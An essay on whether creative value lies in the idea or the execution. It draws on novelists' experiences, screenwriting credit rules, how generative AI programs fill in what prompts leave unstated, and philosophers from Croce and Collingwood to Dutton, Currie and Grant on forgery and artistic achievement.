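# Idea and Execution: Where the Value of Creative Work Lies

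## What is meant by idea, execution and value

Making a poem, film or painting usually involves both thinking of something to make and making it. Writers on art call these the idea (or conception) and the execution, and they have long disagreed about which gives a work its value. The disagreement took on practical importance with the spread of generative AI in the 2020s. Generative AI programs produce text, images, music or video from a written request, called a prompt, so a person with an idea can now get a complete story or picture without writing or painting it. Many critics say this devalues creative work.

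### The fifty-fifty offer

Novelists knew the dispute long before the programs existed, because people offer to tell them a great idea for a book, have them write it, and split the money. Scribendi's *Ideas are Cheap* (2023), an essay in the fantasy novelist Cass Morris's newsletter, reports that almost every professional writer has heard some version of this offer from a neighbor or an in-law. Neil Gaiman's *Where do you get your ideas?* adds the reasoning behind it, which is that the idea is supposedly the hard part and the writing the easy part. The crime novelist Joanna Schaffhausen writes in *No, I Won’t Write Your Book for You* that a couple of people made her the offer before her first book was even out. A reader of the fantasy novelist Patricia Wrede's blog proposed trying it on a lawyer, who would do the research and courtroom work for the reader's lawsuit idea and share the proceeds.

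The offer combines three questions. The first is whether the book already exists, in some sense, once the stranger has thought of it, or only once it has sentences. The second is what makes the work good, and the third is who deserves the credit and the money for it. Novelists usually reply by pointing to the labor involved. Schaffhausen estimates that writing is at least 80 percent of the work, and Gaiman says that creating believable characters is harder than coming up with ideas, and that putting one word after another is harder still. That is a fair objection to splitting the money evenly. It does not answer the other two questions, because difficulty is different from quality, just as copying a novel out by hand is hard but does not make it better.

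Hollywood divides some payments to film writers at a fixed rate, along a line close to the one between idea and execution. The *Screen Credits Manual* of the Writers Guild of America, the screenwriters' union, distinguishes "story" (idea, basic narrative, theme, outlines of action and character) from "screenplay" (dramatic construction, scenes, characterization, dialogue). When different people earn the two credits, the story writer gets 25 percent of the residuals, which are payments for the film's later reuse, and the screenplay writer gets 75 percent, according to the Writers Guild of America East's *Residuals Survival Guide* (2025). In one of the guide's examples, Lionsgate licenses a film to Netflix for $2.5 million and owes a residual of $30,000. Under a split credit, $7,500 would go to the story writer and $22,500 to the screenplay writer.

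The stranger would probably not get even the quarter. The Guild's arbiters consider only written material, and what they count as a story normally has a narrative with characters and action, while the stranger has only a premise. The rate also doesn't measure how much the story contributes to a film. It is the same for a film with a brilliant plot and flat dialogue as for one with a flat plot and brilliant dialogue. The Guild deliberately separates credit from quality. The arbiters are three fellow writers who read the drafts, and they must judge each writer's contribution to the final shooting script without considering how good they think the writing is.

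Something can also shape a work without deserving credit for it. In *Growing the Image*, the philosophers Young and Terrone (2024) imagine one person pouring wine while another photographs the splashes. Nobody controls exactly how the wine moves, and its movement determines much of how the photographs look, yet nobody would credit the wine for them. The terms in the Writers Guild of America East's *Artificial Intelligence* lead to a similar result for scripts. Under them, a generative program is not a writer, and if a studio gives someone a machine-made script to revise, that person counts as the first writer.

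Something can be a work of art and still be poor. In the philosophy thesis *Art, Authorship, and Artificial Intelligence*, Vlaad (2026) argues that some AI-generated images count as artworks under current accounts of art, and that it makes more sense to call the popular ones bad art than to say they are not art. Vlaad treats authorship as a further question. Showing that a generated picture is dull therefore does not show that it isn't art, or that its user didn't make it.

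### Idea, execution, process and medium

An idea, or conception, is what somebody can state before the work exists, such as a premise, a subject, a plan or an instruction. Everyday usage is looser. Gaiman counts a person, a place or an image as an idea if it gives the writer somewhere to begin. Ursula Le Guin, according to Campbell (2017), in *On getting ideas*, thought that people use the word as shorthand for the whole complicated and obscure process of writing. If they do, the idea already includes most of the execution, which leaves little to argue about between the two. The narrower definition avoids this problem by keeping them separate.

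Execution is turning an idea into a finished work in a medium. It includes every decision the maker takes, down to a word or a brushstroke. In *Why A.I. Isn't Going to Make Art*, the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang (2024) bases his case against generative programs on such small decisions.

The medium is the material an artist works in, such as marble, oil paint or recorded sound. A writer's medium is less obvious, since paper and screens hardly matter to a novel. In *The Incompatibilities Between Generative AI and Art* (2025), an interview from Princeton's Center for Digital Humanities, Chiang says it is sentences. Young and Terrone add the idea of recalcitrance, a philosophical term they take from Richard Wollheim for the difficulties that a material presents and that a maker can deal with only by working in it. Watercolor, for example, spreads as it soaks into the paper, and a painter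 learns how to handle that by painting. If media do present such difficulties, then some of the decisions that shape a work could not have been stated beforehand, and by definition those decisions belong to execution.

Process, the widest of the terms, means the whole history of a work's making, from the first idea to the last change, including the false starts. Gaiman once had what he thought was a perfect idea for an issue of his comic *The Sandman*, about a succubus who gives writers ideas in exchange for some of their lives. He began it twice, and each time it failed about halfway through. Then he put his own fear of running out of ideas into it, and it became the story "Calliope." The two failed drafts are part of the process of "Calliope," though readers never see them.

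People commonly divide artistic work into three steps, which is convenient, but real jobs often blur them. *The Work of Art in the Age of Automated Production*, a philosophy paper, calls the steps vision, planning and execution, and uses the *Mona Lisa* as an example. Leonardo and the sitter's husband agree on an idealized portrait; Leonardo plans the scale and decides that Lisa should pose at twilight; then he paints. The paper adds that the painting took years, the vision changed along the way, and apprentices may have done much of the brushwork.

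Whether something counts as idea or execution also depends on what it is compared with. Suppose the premise of a novel is that a widow inherits a lighthouse, and the plot is that she finds a deserter living in the lamp room, hides him through the winter and gives him up in the spring. The plot is execution compared with the premise, because the writer chose it over other possibilities, such as a ghost story or a comedy. But it is only an idea compared with the finished novel, since a novelist given the plot would still have every sentence to write. The same problem arises in the Guild's credit decisions, where a treatment, which is a prose summary of a film, normally counts toward story but in rare cases can earn screenplay credit if it is very detailed.

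In an essay republished in the magazine Academic Matters, the philosophers Nir Eisikovits and Alec Stubbs write that "there's no separating ideas and execution," and that the value lies in working through the details of making something real. They are right that the two mingle in most artists' practice. But they also complain that the image generator DALL-E and the chatbot ChatGPT make skill and practice superfluous, which only makes sense if a person can now supply the idea and skip the rest. The boundary between idea and execution can shift, but at any stage one can still distinguish what the maker has settled from what is still open. With a generative program, the prompt marks that boundary.

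### How a program gets from a prompt to a finished work

A generative program runs on a neural network, which is a very large mathematical formula with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3*, explains how a program for text works. The weights begin as random numbers, so the formula's output is meaningless at first. Developers then run huge amounts of existing writing through it, compare its prediction of each next word with the actual word, and adjust the weights slightly to make the prediction more accurate. After enough of this training, the formula can take in "it was the age of wisdom, it was the age of" and give "foolishness" a high probability. The formula always produces a probability for every word it could choose. After "the widow opened the," for instance, "door" might get 40 percent, "letter" 15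 and "window" 10. (The real units are often pieces of words.) Many programs then pick at random from the likelier candidates, a step called sampling, add the chosen word to the text, and repeat the calculation for the next word. Image programs also combine learned weights with chance, though they don't work word by word.

A ten-word prompt can produce a five-thousand-word story, with the program filling in whatever the prompt leaves open from the patterns in its weights. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025) illustrates this with a picture the Office generated from a prompt for a cat with spectacles and a robe, reading the Sunday paper and smoking a pipe, with further instructions about lighting and style. The Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2* reproduces part of the prompt. Foley & Lardner's *Clarifying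 the Copyrightability of AI-Assisted Works* (2025), a law firm's commentary, points out that the prompt did not specify the cat's breed, coloring, size or pose, or what it wore under the robe. The program "filled in the gaps," in the Office's phrase, which IPWatchdog's *Part Two* (2025) quotes. It also added human hands that the prompt did not mention and omitted the detailed wood that the Office had requested. Because of the random element, the same prompt can produce a different cat the next time, a point that TMCA's *Generative AI and the Copyright Office* also takes from the Office.

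The program failed to follow the instruction about the wood, and a better program may follow it. But the prompt didn't specify a breed, and even a better program would have to fill in such details, because a request much shorter than the work leaves most of the work open. A good program may fill them in a way the user likes. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) tested how reliably that happens with text. The study used 60 plausible requirements across three tasks, an automatic check for each, and prompts that stated only some of them. The models often met the unstated requirements, but inconsistently, and their performance on these was more likely to get worse after an update than their performance on stated ones. Stating every requirement in one prompt didn't solve the problem, because the models of the time followed long, complicated instructions poorly, though newer ones may do better.

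Users can also refine their requests. Eisikovits and Stubbs mention a generated picture that won a prize at the Colorado State Fair after roughly 80 hours of refining the prompt. Young and Terrone compare this kind of work to gardening, in which a person plants, prunes and waits, with real influence over the result but no control over each leaf. Someone who types "watercolor painting of a London street" and takes the first result has chosen the subject and style, but the program has determined whether there are people in the street and where they stand.

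### Four meanings of "devalue"

The complaint that generative programs devalue creative work can mean at least four things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

A loss of value may mean lower prices. The Copyright Office records the fear that artists' works will be used to train programs whose output then competes with them in the market. That could happen even if the output is bad, as long as buyers accept it.

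A loss of value may mean lower esteem among audiences. Eisikovits and Stubbs hold that knowing human effort went into art is part of experiencing it. They cite a scene in the film *Gattaca* in which a pianist finishes a piece, throws his gloves to the audience and turns out to have twelve fingers. The discovery doesn't change the notes the audience heard, only what they believe about the pianist. The example is odd for their purpose, though, because the pianist presumably practiced as hard as anyone, and the audience has to give up a belief about his natural gifts rather than his effort.

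Creative work may have less value to the maker when a program does the execution. Eisikovits and Stubbs describe the absorption that comes with practicing a skill, which psychologists call flow, and Morris calls the work the fun part, where discovery happens. A painter who keeps painting has this even if nobody will buy the paintings, but someone who only prompts a program misses it, however good the picture is.

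Finally, it may mean that the works have less artistic merit. Prices are poor evidence of artistic merit. In 2018 the auction house Christie's offered the *Portrait of Edmond de Belamy*, describing it as the product of artificial intelligence and not of a human mind. *Just Fake! Why Generative AI Art is a Myth* (Blog of the APA, 2026) reports that it sold for $432,500, against an estimate of $7,000 to $10,000. It was the first work of its kind at auction, and the buyer may have been paying for that rather than for its merit as a portrait.

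Philosophers who write about creativity have made similar distinctions. *The Work of Art in the Age of Automated Production* collects definitions of value as practical usefulness, intrinsic merit, money and the regard of a relevant community. The list omits value to the maker, which the novelists talk about with the most feeling. The four kinds of value can still affect one another. Some commenters told the U.S. Copyright Office they worried that a flood of AI-generated work would weaken the incentive for humans to create. If fewer people could afford to spend years learning to write or paint well, the merit of new work might fall after prices did. That causal prediction needs evidence beyond the fall in prices.

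## The view that the work is complete in the artist's mind

The belief that an artist's real work happens in the mind is older than the philosophers who defended it most fully. Italian writers of the Renaissance ranked *disegno*, a word that means both drawing and design, above the manual labor of painting and carving. Giorgio Vasari, a painter who wrote the lives of other artists, said in 1568 that *disegno* came from the intellect and was the father of architecture, sculpture and painting. The ranking suited artists who wanted a higher social standing than carpenters and masons, who also worked with their hands.

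Two centuries later Gotthold Ephraim Lessing gave this thought to Conti, a court painter in his play *Emilia Galotti* (1772). Conti complains to his prince that much is lost on the long way from the eye through the arm to the brush. He then asks, expecting the answer yes, whether Raphael would still have been the greatest genius among painters if he had been born without hands. On his view the hand can only lose part of what the eye has seen, so the best version of any picture is the one only the painter sees.

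### Croce: to have an image is to have expressed it

The fullest argument for this view comes from the Neapolitan philosopher Benedetto Croce (1909), in *Aesthetic as Science of Expression and General Linguistic*. He starts from intuition, by which he means grasping a particular thing, such as a face or a tint of sky, before classifying it or asking whether it is real. A raw sensation becomes an intuition only when the mind gives it form, and Croce calls this shaping expression. Expression need not involve words or other people. A painter expresses in line and color and a composer in sound, and both can do it in their heads. So nobody has an intuition first and then searches for a way to express it, and a person without the expression has only a vague impression.

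Croce's evidence is what happens when people try to produce what they think they have in mind. Someone who believes they can picture the coast of Sicily picks up a pencil and finds that they can't draw its bends. Others say that they have important thoughts but cannot express them, and Croce replies that if they really had the thoughts, they would have put them into words. He flatly rejects the common belief that anyone could have imagined one of Raphael's Madonnas and that Raphael differed only in being able to paint it. He says that people usually see just enough to get by, which he compares to reading the index of a book instead of the book. They notice that a friend is smiling but not the particular traits that make up the smile, and the painter is a painter because he does notice them. Croce quotes Michelangelo's remark that "one paints, not with one's hands, but with one's brain," and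 retells the story that Leonardo shocked the prior of a convent by standing in front of the *Last Supper* for days without touching it.

Croce then divides the production of a work into four steps: impressions, expression, the pleasure that accompanies expression, and translation into physical things such as sounds or painted shapes. He counts only expression as art. He calls the translation externalization and considers it a practical act, because an artist can choose whether to write a poem down but cannot choose what vision to have. For him, the manuscript or canvas is an aid to memory that lets the artist or someone else produce the same intuition again. Technique is the knowledge that serves externalization, such as how to mix plaster or cast bronze. When critics credit a novelist with a new technique, he thinks they are talking about the novel itself.

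Painters often seem to discover a picture by painting it, which looks like a problem for this account. Croce answers that a painter never makes a stroke without first seeing it in imagination, unless the stroke is only an aid to concentration, as solitude can be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Croce’s Aesthetics* quotes a later passage in which he concedes that imagining and painting alternate so fast that the border between them is hard to find. He still insists that the border exists, and that a painter corrects any stroke that has run ahead of the image.

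Croce's theory places all artistic value in the mind, but it doesn't support the stranger who offers a novelist a premise in exchange for half the money. A novel that existed in Croce's sense would already have its sentences, so what he calls intuition includes many of the decisions that the previous section defined as execution. He agrees with the novelists that the premise isn't the book, though he disagrees with them about where writing takes place.

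The pencil test proves less than Croce needs, however. A thought that disappears when someone tries to write it down may never have been there, but successful writing doesn't prove that the thought came first, because the writing may have produced it. Failure is ambiguous too. A person can hear a tune perfectly in their head and still sing it flat, and Lessing's handless Raphael would fail the test completely. The philosopher C. J. Ducasse objected in 1929 that however closely people look at a vase of flowers, they have not made a work of art until they draw or paint it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy endorses this objection. Croce could reply that they have made a very small one, because he thinks ordinary seeing and art differ only in degree. That reply is consistent, but it stretches the word "art" far beyond its usual meaning.

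### Collingwood: art does not need a plan

R. G. Collingwood, an Oxford philosopher who translated some of Croce's work, reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. Collingwood's *The Principles of Art* (1938) begins with craft, the power to produce a preconceived result by consciously controlled action. He lists six marks of craft. It distinguishes means from ends, planning from execution, raw material from finished product, and form from matter. The planner thinks of the end before the means, while the worker must carry out the means to reach the end. Crafts also depend on one another, as when a sawmill supplies planks to a joiner.

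The distinction between planning and execution matters most here. For Collingwood, a craftsman knows precisely what he is going to make, so someone who sets out to make a table measuring somewhere between two feet by four and three feet by six is not a craftsman.

Collingwood denies that an artist has to carry out a plan made in advance. A poet out walking finds a line in his head, then another, dislikes them, and alters them until they satisfy him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collingwood's Aesthetics* explains that if the poet had anything like a blueprint for the poem, he would already have composed it. A sculptor playing with clay may likewise find it turning into a little dancing man. Collingwood also denies that words are the raw material of a poem in the way that iron is the raw material of a horseshoe. Ben Jonson did not decide to use "thy" five times and "bright" three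 times, collect the words, and then arrange them into a hymn.

Collingwood describes table-making as completing a plan in the mind and then carrying it out, though readers can easily take this as his account of art. The walking poet is already making the poem when he rejects a line, and this counts as execution in the sense used here, except that he does it without paper. Collingwood also allows artists to plan. He thinks it may well be true that only trifling works can do without any plan, and that the greatest always contain some planning. But he rejects a definition of art that makes a plan compulsory, as well as the opposite, romantic definition, which treats the lack of a plan as a positive force and calls it inspiration.

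In *The Croce-Collingwood Theory of Art*, Hospers (1956) applies the theory to architecture, an art that plainly needs plans. The builder is a craftsman who follows the architect's specifications, but the architect is no better able than a composer to know in advance what the finished design will be. On this theory, the art lies in making the plan.

Collingwood argues that a composer who has made up a tune in his head has really made a tune, whereas an engineer who claimed to have built a bridge but had built it only in his head would be a liar or a fool. The tune is "already complete and perfect" before anybody plays it. The written score is a notation from which others can reconstruct the tune, much as drawings let other engineers grasp the plan of a bridge. A performance is a series of noises that helps attentive listeners rebuild the tune in their own minds.

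The ideal theory holds that a work exists in the mind and that the physical object only records it. Collingwood's examples suit this theory well because a person can hold a short tune or lyric in the head from beginning to end. His view of skill also fits the theory. He admires Jonson's intricate patterns of rhyme and alliteration, and says that the best art requires that level of skill. But he thinks Jonson was a great poet because of his imaginative vision of the goddess in the poem, which made the skill worth using.

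### Wollheim's objections

Richard Wollheim attacked what he called the Croce-Collingwood theory in *Art and Its Objects* (1968). *British Idealist Aesthetics* (Kobayashi 2009) quotes his summary of the theory, which holds that the work is an inner state of the artist, that the artist reaches this state by organizing and unifying, and that the artist may then put it into public form but need not. Wollheim drew out an awkward consequence. If making something public is optional, an artist's ability could flourish in a world with no means of making anything public, so there could be a great painter in a society without paint.

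That seems wrong, because even an imagined watercolor depends on knowing how real watercolor behaves. Hospers had already given part of the answer. He says that, on the theory, an artistic intuition always comes in a medium, so a man who has Miltonic stanzas in his head is a Milton even if he never writes them down, but a man with grand feelings and no stanzas is not. This answers the charge that the theory leaves out the medium altogether, but the imagined medium still depends on the physical one. A painter with twenty years of practice may be able to foresee a brushstroke accurately, but a beginner cannot.

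A mental picture also seems to lack the definite detail of a real one. The French philosopher Alain challenged people who claimed to have an image of the Panthéon in Paris to count its columns. They could not do it from the image, although anyone standing in front of the building can. A painted face has an exact width of mouth and an exact shade under the eye, and an imagined face may have neither. This objection is weak for a sonnet, because a person can remember every word of one. It is strong for a large painting, and hardly anyone could compose every word of a long novel in their head. John Milton, who was blind when he composed *Paradise Lost*, worked out passages in his mind, but he needed a secretary to write them down as the poem grew.

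The other main objection is that if the work is in the artist's mind, there is no object that both the artist and the public can reach. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, each viewer of Botticelli's *Venus* would have a private *Venus*, and two people who disagreed about the painting would be describing different things. Collingwood accepts that nobody can be certain of having the artist's experience, but he thinks the same is true of all conversation, in which people become more confident that they understand as the other person keeps making sense. He had enjoyed T. S. Eliot's "Sweeney Among the Nightingales" for years before he worked out what was happening in it, and he thought he had understood enough to value it. This shows that partial understanding is possible, but not what is being partly understood, and the obvious candidate is the printed poem. The Encyclopedia's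 entry on Collingwood suggests that he could have identified the work with the physical object and lost little of importance.

### Did Collingwood hold the theory?

Some of Collingwood's defenders reply that Wollheim attacked a theory Collingwood never held. Vardoulakis (2006), in *Total Imagination and Ontology in R. G. Collingwood*, reports an argument that Aaron Ridley made in 1997 from Collingwood's pages on Cézanne. Collingwood says there that Cézanne painted as if feeling his way around solid objects, and concludes that "a man paints with his hands, not with his eyes." Someone who believed this could hardly think paint was irrelevant to painting. Kobayashi agrees with Ridley and holds that the ideal theory is Croce's alone. She points out that Wollheim quotes only from the first of the three parts of Collingwood's book, and that Collingwood describes that part as provisional in a footnote.

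The third part changes this account. Collingwood relies there on the testimony of a painter, who told him that only a person who paints well can see well, and that only a person who sees well can paint well. According to this painter, seeing and painting develop together, so the inner experience is not complete before the painting begins. Collingwood calls the whole "painting imaginatively." Someone who only looks at a landscape has a thinner experience than someone who paints it, and the canvas records the richer one. This differs greatly from Conti's complaint about the arm, since the arm now contributes to what the painter sees.

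But the third part does not withdraw the ideal theory. In the same chapter Collingwood repeats that a work of art in the proper sense exists solely in the artist's head, and says he hopes no reader has been inattentive enough to think he has denied it. The painted picture is not the work, though its production is "somehow necessarily connected" with the imaginative experience that is. Kobayashi also quotes a letter in which Collingwood told Croce that the doctrine of the book was "in all essentials your own." This is hard to reconcile with her claim that the theory belongs to Croce alone, even if Collingwood was partly being polite. Wollheim is therefore right that Collingwood places the work in the artist's head, though Ridley is also right about the importance of paint.

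Dönmez (2015), in *Collingwood and ‘Art Proper’*, accepts that Collingwood held the ideal theory and argues that he was consistent. Wollheim had accused Collingwood of contradicting himself by putting the work in the mind and then calling the audience essential. On Dönmez's reading, imagination is enough to make something art, while the audience and the physical object are necessary for finding out whether it is good art. This fits Collingwood's remark that artists look to the public because they can't trust their own verdict that a work is good. It fits his example of the painter less well, because if handling paint supplies part of the experience, it helps to make the work as well as to judge it.

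A third response is that the work is what the artist does. Vardoulakis takes "work" in "work of art" to mean labor, as the German word *Arbeit* does, and Collins and Williams (2024), in *Collingwood on "Painting Imaginatively" and the Expressive Nature of the Artwork*, identify the work with the artist's expressive activity rather than its product. Collingwood's text gives this some support, since he sums up his first part by calling a work of art proper a total activity that the audience grasps through imagination. The reading also answers two of Wollheim's objections, because if painting is part of the activity, the medium is already included and the artist doesn't need a fully detailed image before starting. But it makes the *Last Supper* something Leonardo did in the 1490s, and the wall in Milan that people queue to see only what it left behind. Collingwood would probably have accepted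 this, but people who look after paintings, or argue about them, generally take the physical painting to be the work.

### Handing the making to someone else

The strict version, in which the artist has every detail in mind and the hand only copies it, is defensible for short poems, tunes and other works that a person can hold complete in memory. For painting and sculpture, and probably for long prose, the defensible version is in the third part of *The Principles of Art*, where the artist imagines the work through making it by hand. The two versions have different consequences for delegation.

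On the strict version of this view, delegating the execution takes nothing away from the work as long as the conception is complete. Milton's secretaries chose none of the words of *Paradise Lost*, so the poem is still fully his even though they wrote it down. Conceptual art, in which the artist may supply only an instruction, is a harder case, and so are generative programs. Someone who types a request for a cat in a robe, as the U.S. Copyright Office did, has not imagined a particular cat, so the resulting picture does not externalize an image from the user's mind. In Croce's terms, the user is closer to a member of the audience, who forms an intuition of the cat by looking at the picture.

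That changes somewhat if the user keeps rejecting cats until one looks right. Collingwood's poet also reaches his poem by rejecting lines that dissatisfy him, so it would be unfair to count his rejections as art and the user's as nothing. But the poet finds the replacement lines himself, while the user gets the next cat from the program.

On the later version, even a user who starts with a vivid and detailed picture in mind never finds out what painting it would have added. Collingwood thinks viewers lose by this too, because a good picture gives them the experience of someone who has looked at the subject and painted it, which is why people see more in a picture than in the thing itself. He supports this with the word of one painter and an appeal to what readers have noticed in front of good pictures. A skeptic could accept that painting enriches the painter and still doubt that viewers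 can tell this from the finished canvas.

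## The view that a work is valued as an achievement

Viewers often can't tell from a finished canvas how the painter worked, but many of them care anyway. Philosophers usually examine this through forgery, and they most often discuss Han van Meegeren, a Dutch painter who resented the critics for ignoring him. In 1937 the Boymans Museum in Rotterdam unveiled his *Christ and the Disciples at Emmaus*, which an eminent scholar of Dutch art declared "every inch a Vermeer." The philosopher Denis Dutton (1979), in *Artistic Crimes*, describes how van Meegeren ground his own lapis lazuli, collected old canvases, worked out how to crack the paint convincingly, and used only badger-hair brushes in case a modern bristle stuck to the surface. He had meant to embarrass the critics by revealing the hoax, but the first fake made so much money that he kept going and painted over a dozen. After the Second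 World War one of them turned up in the collection of the Nazi leader Hermann Göring. The Dutch authorities put van Meegeren on trial for selling a national treasure to the enemy, and he then confessed that he had painted it.

### The perfect fake

The confession didn't change how any of the paintings looked. If a fake and an original look the same, it is hard to say why anyone should prefer the original as art. Alfred Lessing, a twentieth-century philosopher (not the playwright who invented Conti), argued that there is no aesthetic reason to. The novelist Arthur Koestler agreed. He thought that people who paid a fortune for a Picasso drawing but had no interest in a copy they couldn't tell from it were confused or snobbish. The American philosopher Monroe Beardsley stated the general principle that two objects with no observable difference cannot differ in aesthetic value. Lessing conceded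 that the fake Vermeers lack originality, since Vermeer had worked out how to paint that way three centuries earlier, but he treated this as a fact about art history, not about the picture. Dutton later included essays by both Lessing and Beardsley in *The Forger's Art* (1983).

Dutton illustrates his own answer with two friends, Smith and Jones, listening to a new recording of Liszt's *Transcendental Études*. The pianist's speed and accuracy thrill Smith until Jones tells him that the pianist played at practice tempo and engineers sped up the recording. On Koestler's view, Smith is a snob to lose his enthusiasm, because the sound hasn't changed. Dutton thinks Smith is right to be disappointed, because he had been admiring a feat of playing that nobody performed.

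Dutton holds that every work of art is a performance in this sense, including paintings and songs, because each is the result of somebody dealing with a problem. Painters in fifteenth-century Italy had to give the Virgin Mary a red robe and a blue cloak, colors that are hard to harmonize. Ghirlandaio made the cloak smaller and toned it down with gray, and Filippino Lippi used the cloak to hide the robe completely. A viewer who knows the rule can see how the painter solved the problem, as well as enjoying the colors. So for Dutton a forgery is harmful because it misrepresents what somebody achieved. A wrong name on the label may matter very little. If a decent stanza by Keats turned out to be by Shelley, nobody would need to revise their opinion of it much. But a musician who announces an improvisation and then plays a prepared piece deceives his audience, even though every note is his own.

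In *Art and achievement* (2019), which collects the main objections to this approach, James Grant finds a gap in Dutton's argument. Misrepresenting an achievement is a moral fault, but a moral fault in the seller doesn't obviously make the painting worse. Grant thinks Dutton must also claim that the forgery is a worse painting because it is a lesser achievement than the painting it is passed off as. That claim is the achievement theory, on which a work is good at least partly because making it was an achievement.

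The puzzle also assumes that the fake and the original look the same, and in van Meegeren's case that probably wasn't true for long. His first fake was a plausible Vermeer, though the faces had van Meegeren's heavy-lidded eyes. Each later fake had more of his mannerisms, and Dutton suggests that people accepted these because they were comparing them with the earlier fakes. He calls some of the last ones "execrable Vermeers." The philosopher Sherri Irvin similarly argues in *Forgery and Aesthetic Understanding* that an undetected forgery harms more than opinions of the forged work. People learn to see Vermeer by looking at Vermeers, and a few fakes among them will change what people notice in the rest. This weakens Lessing's position somewhat, because how a painting looks to someone depends on which other paintings they have seen and what they believe about them, but it doesn't settle the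 case of a perfect copy.

### How a work seems to have been made

In a 1979 essay on style, the philosopher Kendall Walton rejects what he calls the "cobbler model" of art, the view that people can value a work without caring how it was made, as they can value shoes that fit and last. He argues that when people call poems, pictures and performances bold, deliberate, witty, sentimental or flamboyant, they are describing how the works seem to have been made. Dutton borrows a similar point from John Dewey. If an object you took for a primitive carving turned out to be a natural accident, you could still call it jagged or fragile, but you would no longer call it witty or economical.

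Walton relies on how a work seems to have been made, which causes difficulty with cases like Half Dome, a cliff in Yosemite that looks as though someone had sliced it with an enormous knife but has no style. Gregory Currie (2021), in *The agency in art*, proposes that only something somebody made can have a style, and that its style depends partly on how it seems to have been made, provided the maker didn't produce that appearance by accident. A painter may work slowly and carefully to make a picture look as though it had been dashed off in high spirits, and that look belongs to the picture's style because producing it was part of what the painter did.

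Currie also thinks Walton's examples are untypical. Critics who admire a painting's balance don't mean that the painter worked in a balanced way, and *Paradise Lost* gets much of its style from Milton's decision to write in blank verse, which is a fact about what he did more than how he did it. People can also understand how a work was made without watching the process. A film of the painter's arm would teach a viewer little, since clumsy movements can produce a graceful picture. The quality of the technique and the ideas is what matters, and Currie thinks the finished picture is the best evidence of it.

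This is a good argument that people describe art by referring to how it was made, but a weaker argument that it must have been made in any particular way. A user can ask a generative program for thick, impatient brushstrokes and receive a picture that appears to have them. On the cobbler model, the picture lacks nothing. On Currie's version, the impatient look does come from a deliberate act, but that act was asking for it, so a critic who praised the confident handling of the paint would be praising the wrong thing.

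### Whether the work is the object or the act

In *An Ontology of Art* (1989), Currie went much further. He claimed that a work of art is an action, the composing or painting, and that the canvas on the wall is only its result. This resembles the reading of Collingwood on which the work is the artist's expressive activity. More precisely, Currie identified the work with a type of action, which more than one person could in principle perform. David Davies, in *Art as Performance* (2004), instead identified it with the particular act the artist performed. For Davies, viewers attend to the canvas in order to appreciate that act.

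One of Davies's arguments is that some descriptions only make sense if they apply to an act. Critics call Brahms's second piano sonata Liszt-influenced, but Liszt influenced Brahms's composing, not a pattern of notes. Currie, who has since given up his old view, replies that people often use ordinary words in such extended senses. They call both a man and a chair uncomfortable without implying that the chair feels anything. Likewise, a sonata can be Liszt-influenced in the sense that Liszt influenced its composer.

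Currie now agrees with his critics that his 1989 theory overreached, and he is content to say that Duccio's *Annunciation* is the thing hanging in the National Gallery in London. He even thinks that a paint spill could have produced the *Mona Lisa*, and that the same picture might then have deserved no appreciation. He compares this to how we admire people for what they are actually like, not for what they would have been like in every possible circumstance.

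Currie has not gone back to the cobbler model, though. He holds that the artist's activity is the center of everything a viewer needs to know, and that other background facts matter insofar as they help explain it. These include how quickly fresco dries compared with oil, and even the methods fifteenth-century Italians used to estimate the volume of barrels and tents, since Piero della Francesca may have painted a pavilion partly to invite viewers to estimate its volume. Currie points out that he and Davies can agree about all of these facts and still disagree about whether the artist's activity is the work. Davies's theory therefore adds little to Currie's milder one on the question of where value lies, and it requires giving up the ordinary belief that museums contain works of art.

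### When achievement and merit come apart

The strong version of the achievement theory holds that all of a work's artistic merit comes from its being an achievement. The weak version holds that achievement supplies some of the merit and that the work may have more from other sources. Dutton is best read as holding the weak version, because he thinks that people who care only about a work's origins are as philistine as people who care only about its surface. Currie's 1989 book comes closer to the strong version. Grant argues against both.

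Currie first asks which achievements count. James Boswell wrote his biography of Samuel Johnson after losing his wife, while drinking heavily and failing as a lawyer and a politician. The literary historian Pat Rogers says that these facts make the book a greater human achievement but not better literature. Currie accepts this about Boswell, but he is less sure about the pianist Dinu Lipatti, who gave his last concert against medical advice and died soon afterwards, or about Beethoven's deafness. He thinks that listeners who hear the music differently because they know these things may be hearing it properly. One possible difference is that deafness changed the task of composing, whereas Boswell's drinking made it harder to sit down and write but didn't change the literary problems he had to solve.

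An obvious fix is to count only artistic achievements, but Grant replies that this may get the explanation backward. Writing *Ulysses* was a great artistic achievement partly because *Ulysses* is a great novel, and it would be odd to say that the novel is great because writing it was a great achievement. Likewise, a scientific theory that explains more is a better theory, and finding it is a greater feat for that reason. Grant admits that the weak version might have a reply, since a work's initial merit could make it an artistic achievement, and that achievement could then add more merit. But if he is right about the order, calling the novel an achievement mostly expresses how much praise Joyce deserves, and the novel's quality must come from something else.

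Some merit comes by luck. Grant imagines an actor with no sense of comic timing who simply counts to two before delivering her line. One night two seconds happens to be exactly right, and the line is hilarious. Her delivery was good, but she deserves no credit for it. This case refutes the strong version because it shows merit without achievement, though the weak version can accept it.

Grant's next objection applies to both versions. An achievement can be greater because it took more skill, difficulty or effort, or because it had better results, as when one rescuer saves ten thousand lives and another, working just as hard and as well, saves twenty. Two violinists might play a piece with equal skill, one of them on a Stradivarius, and that performance will be better because it sounds sweeter and fuller. An achievement theorist has to add that it is also better because it is a greater achievement,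 which seems to explain nothing. The same goes for two horror films by equally skilled crews, one of which has newer technology and a more convincing monster. Grant calls this one explanation too many. The objection rests on a judgment about what sounds plausible, but I can't see any reason to reject it except to save the theory.

### Excellence without effort

Grant's own view is that a work gains merit from the excellence it shows, meaning the skill, imagination, intelligence or perceptiveness of what the artist did and thought while making it. A Liszt study played at dazzling speed is better than the same study played at an ordinary pace because it is more virtuosic. Van Meegeren's pictures show great technical skill, but inventing a manner of painting in the 1660s took more imagination than imitating it in the 1930s. In an example from the philosopher Andrew Huddleston, a machine firing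 paint at random happens to produce an exact match for Giorgione's *Tempest*. Huddleston thinks the array has no artistic value because nobody achieved it. Grant replies that it also shows nobody's skill or imagination, so the idea of achievement isn't needed to explain why it lacks value.

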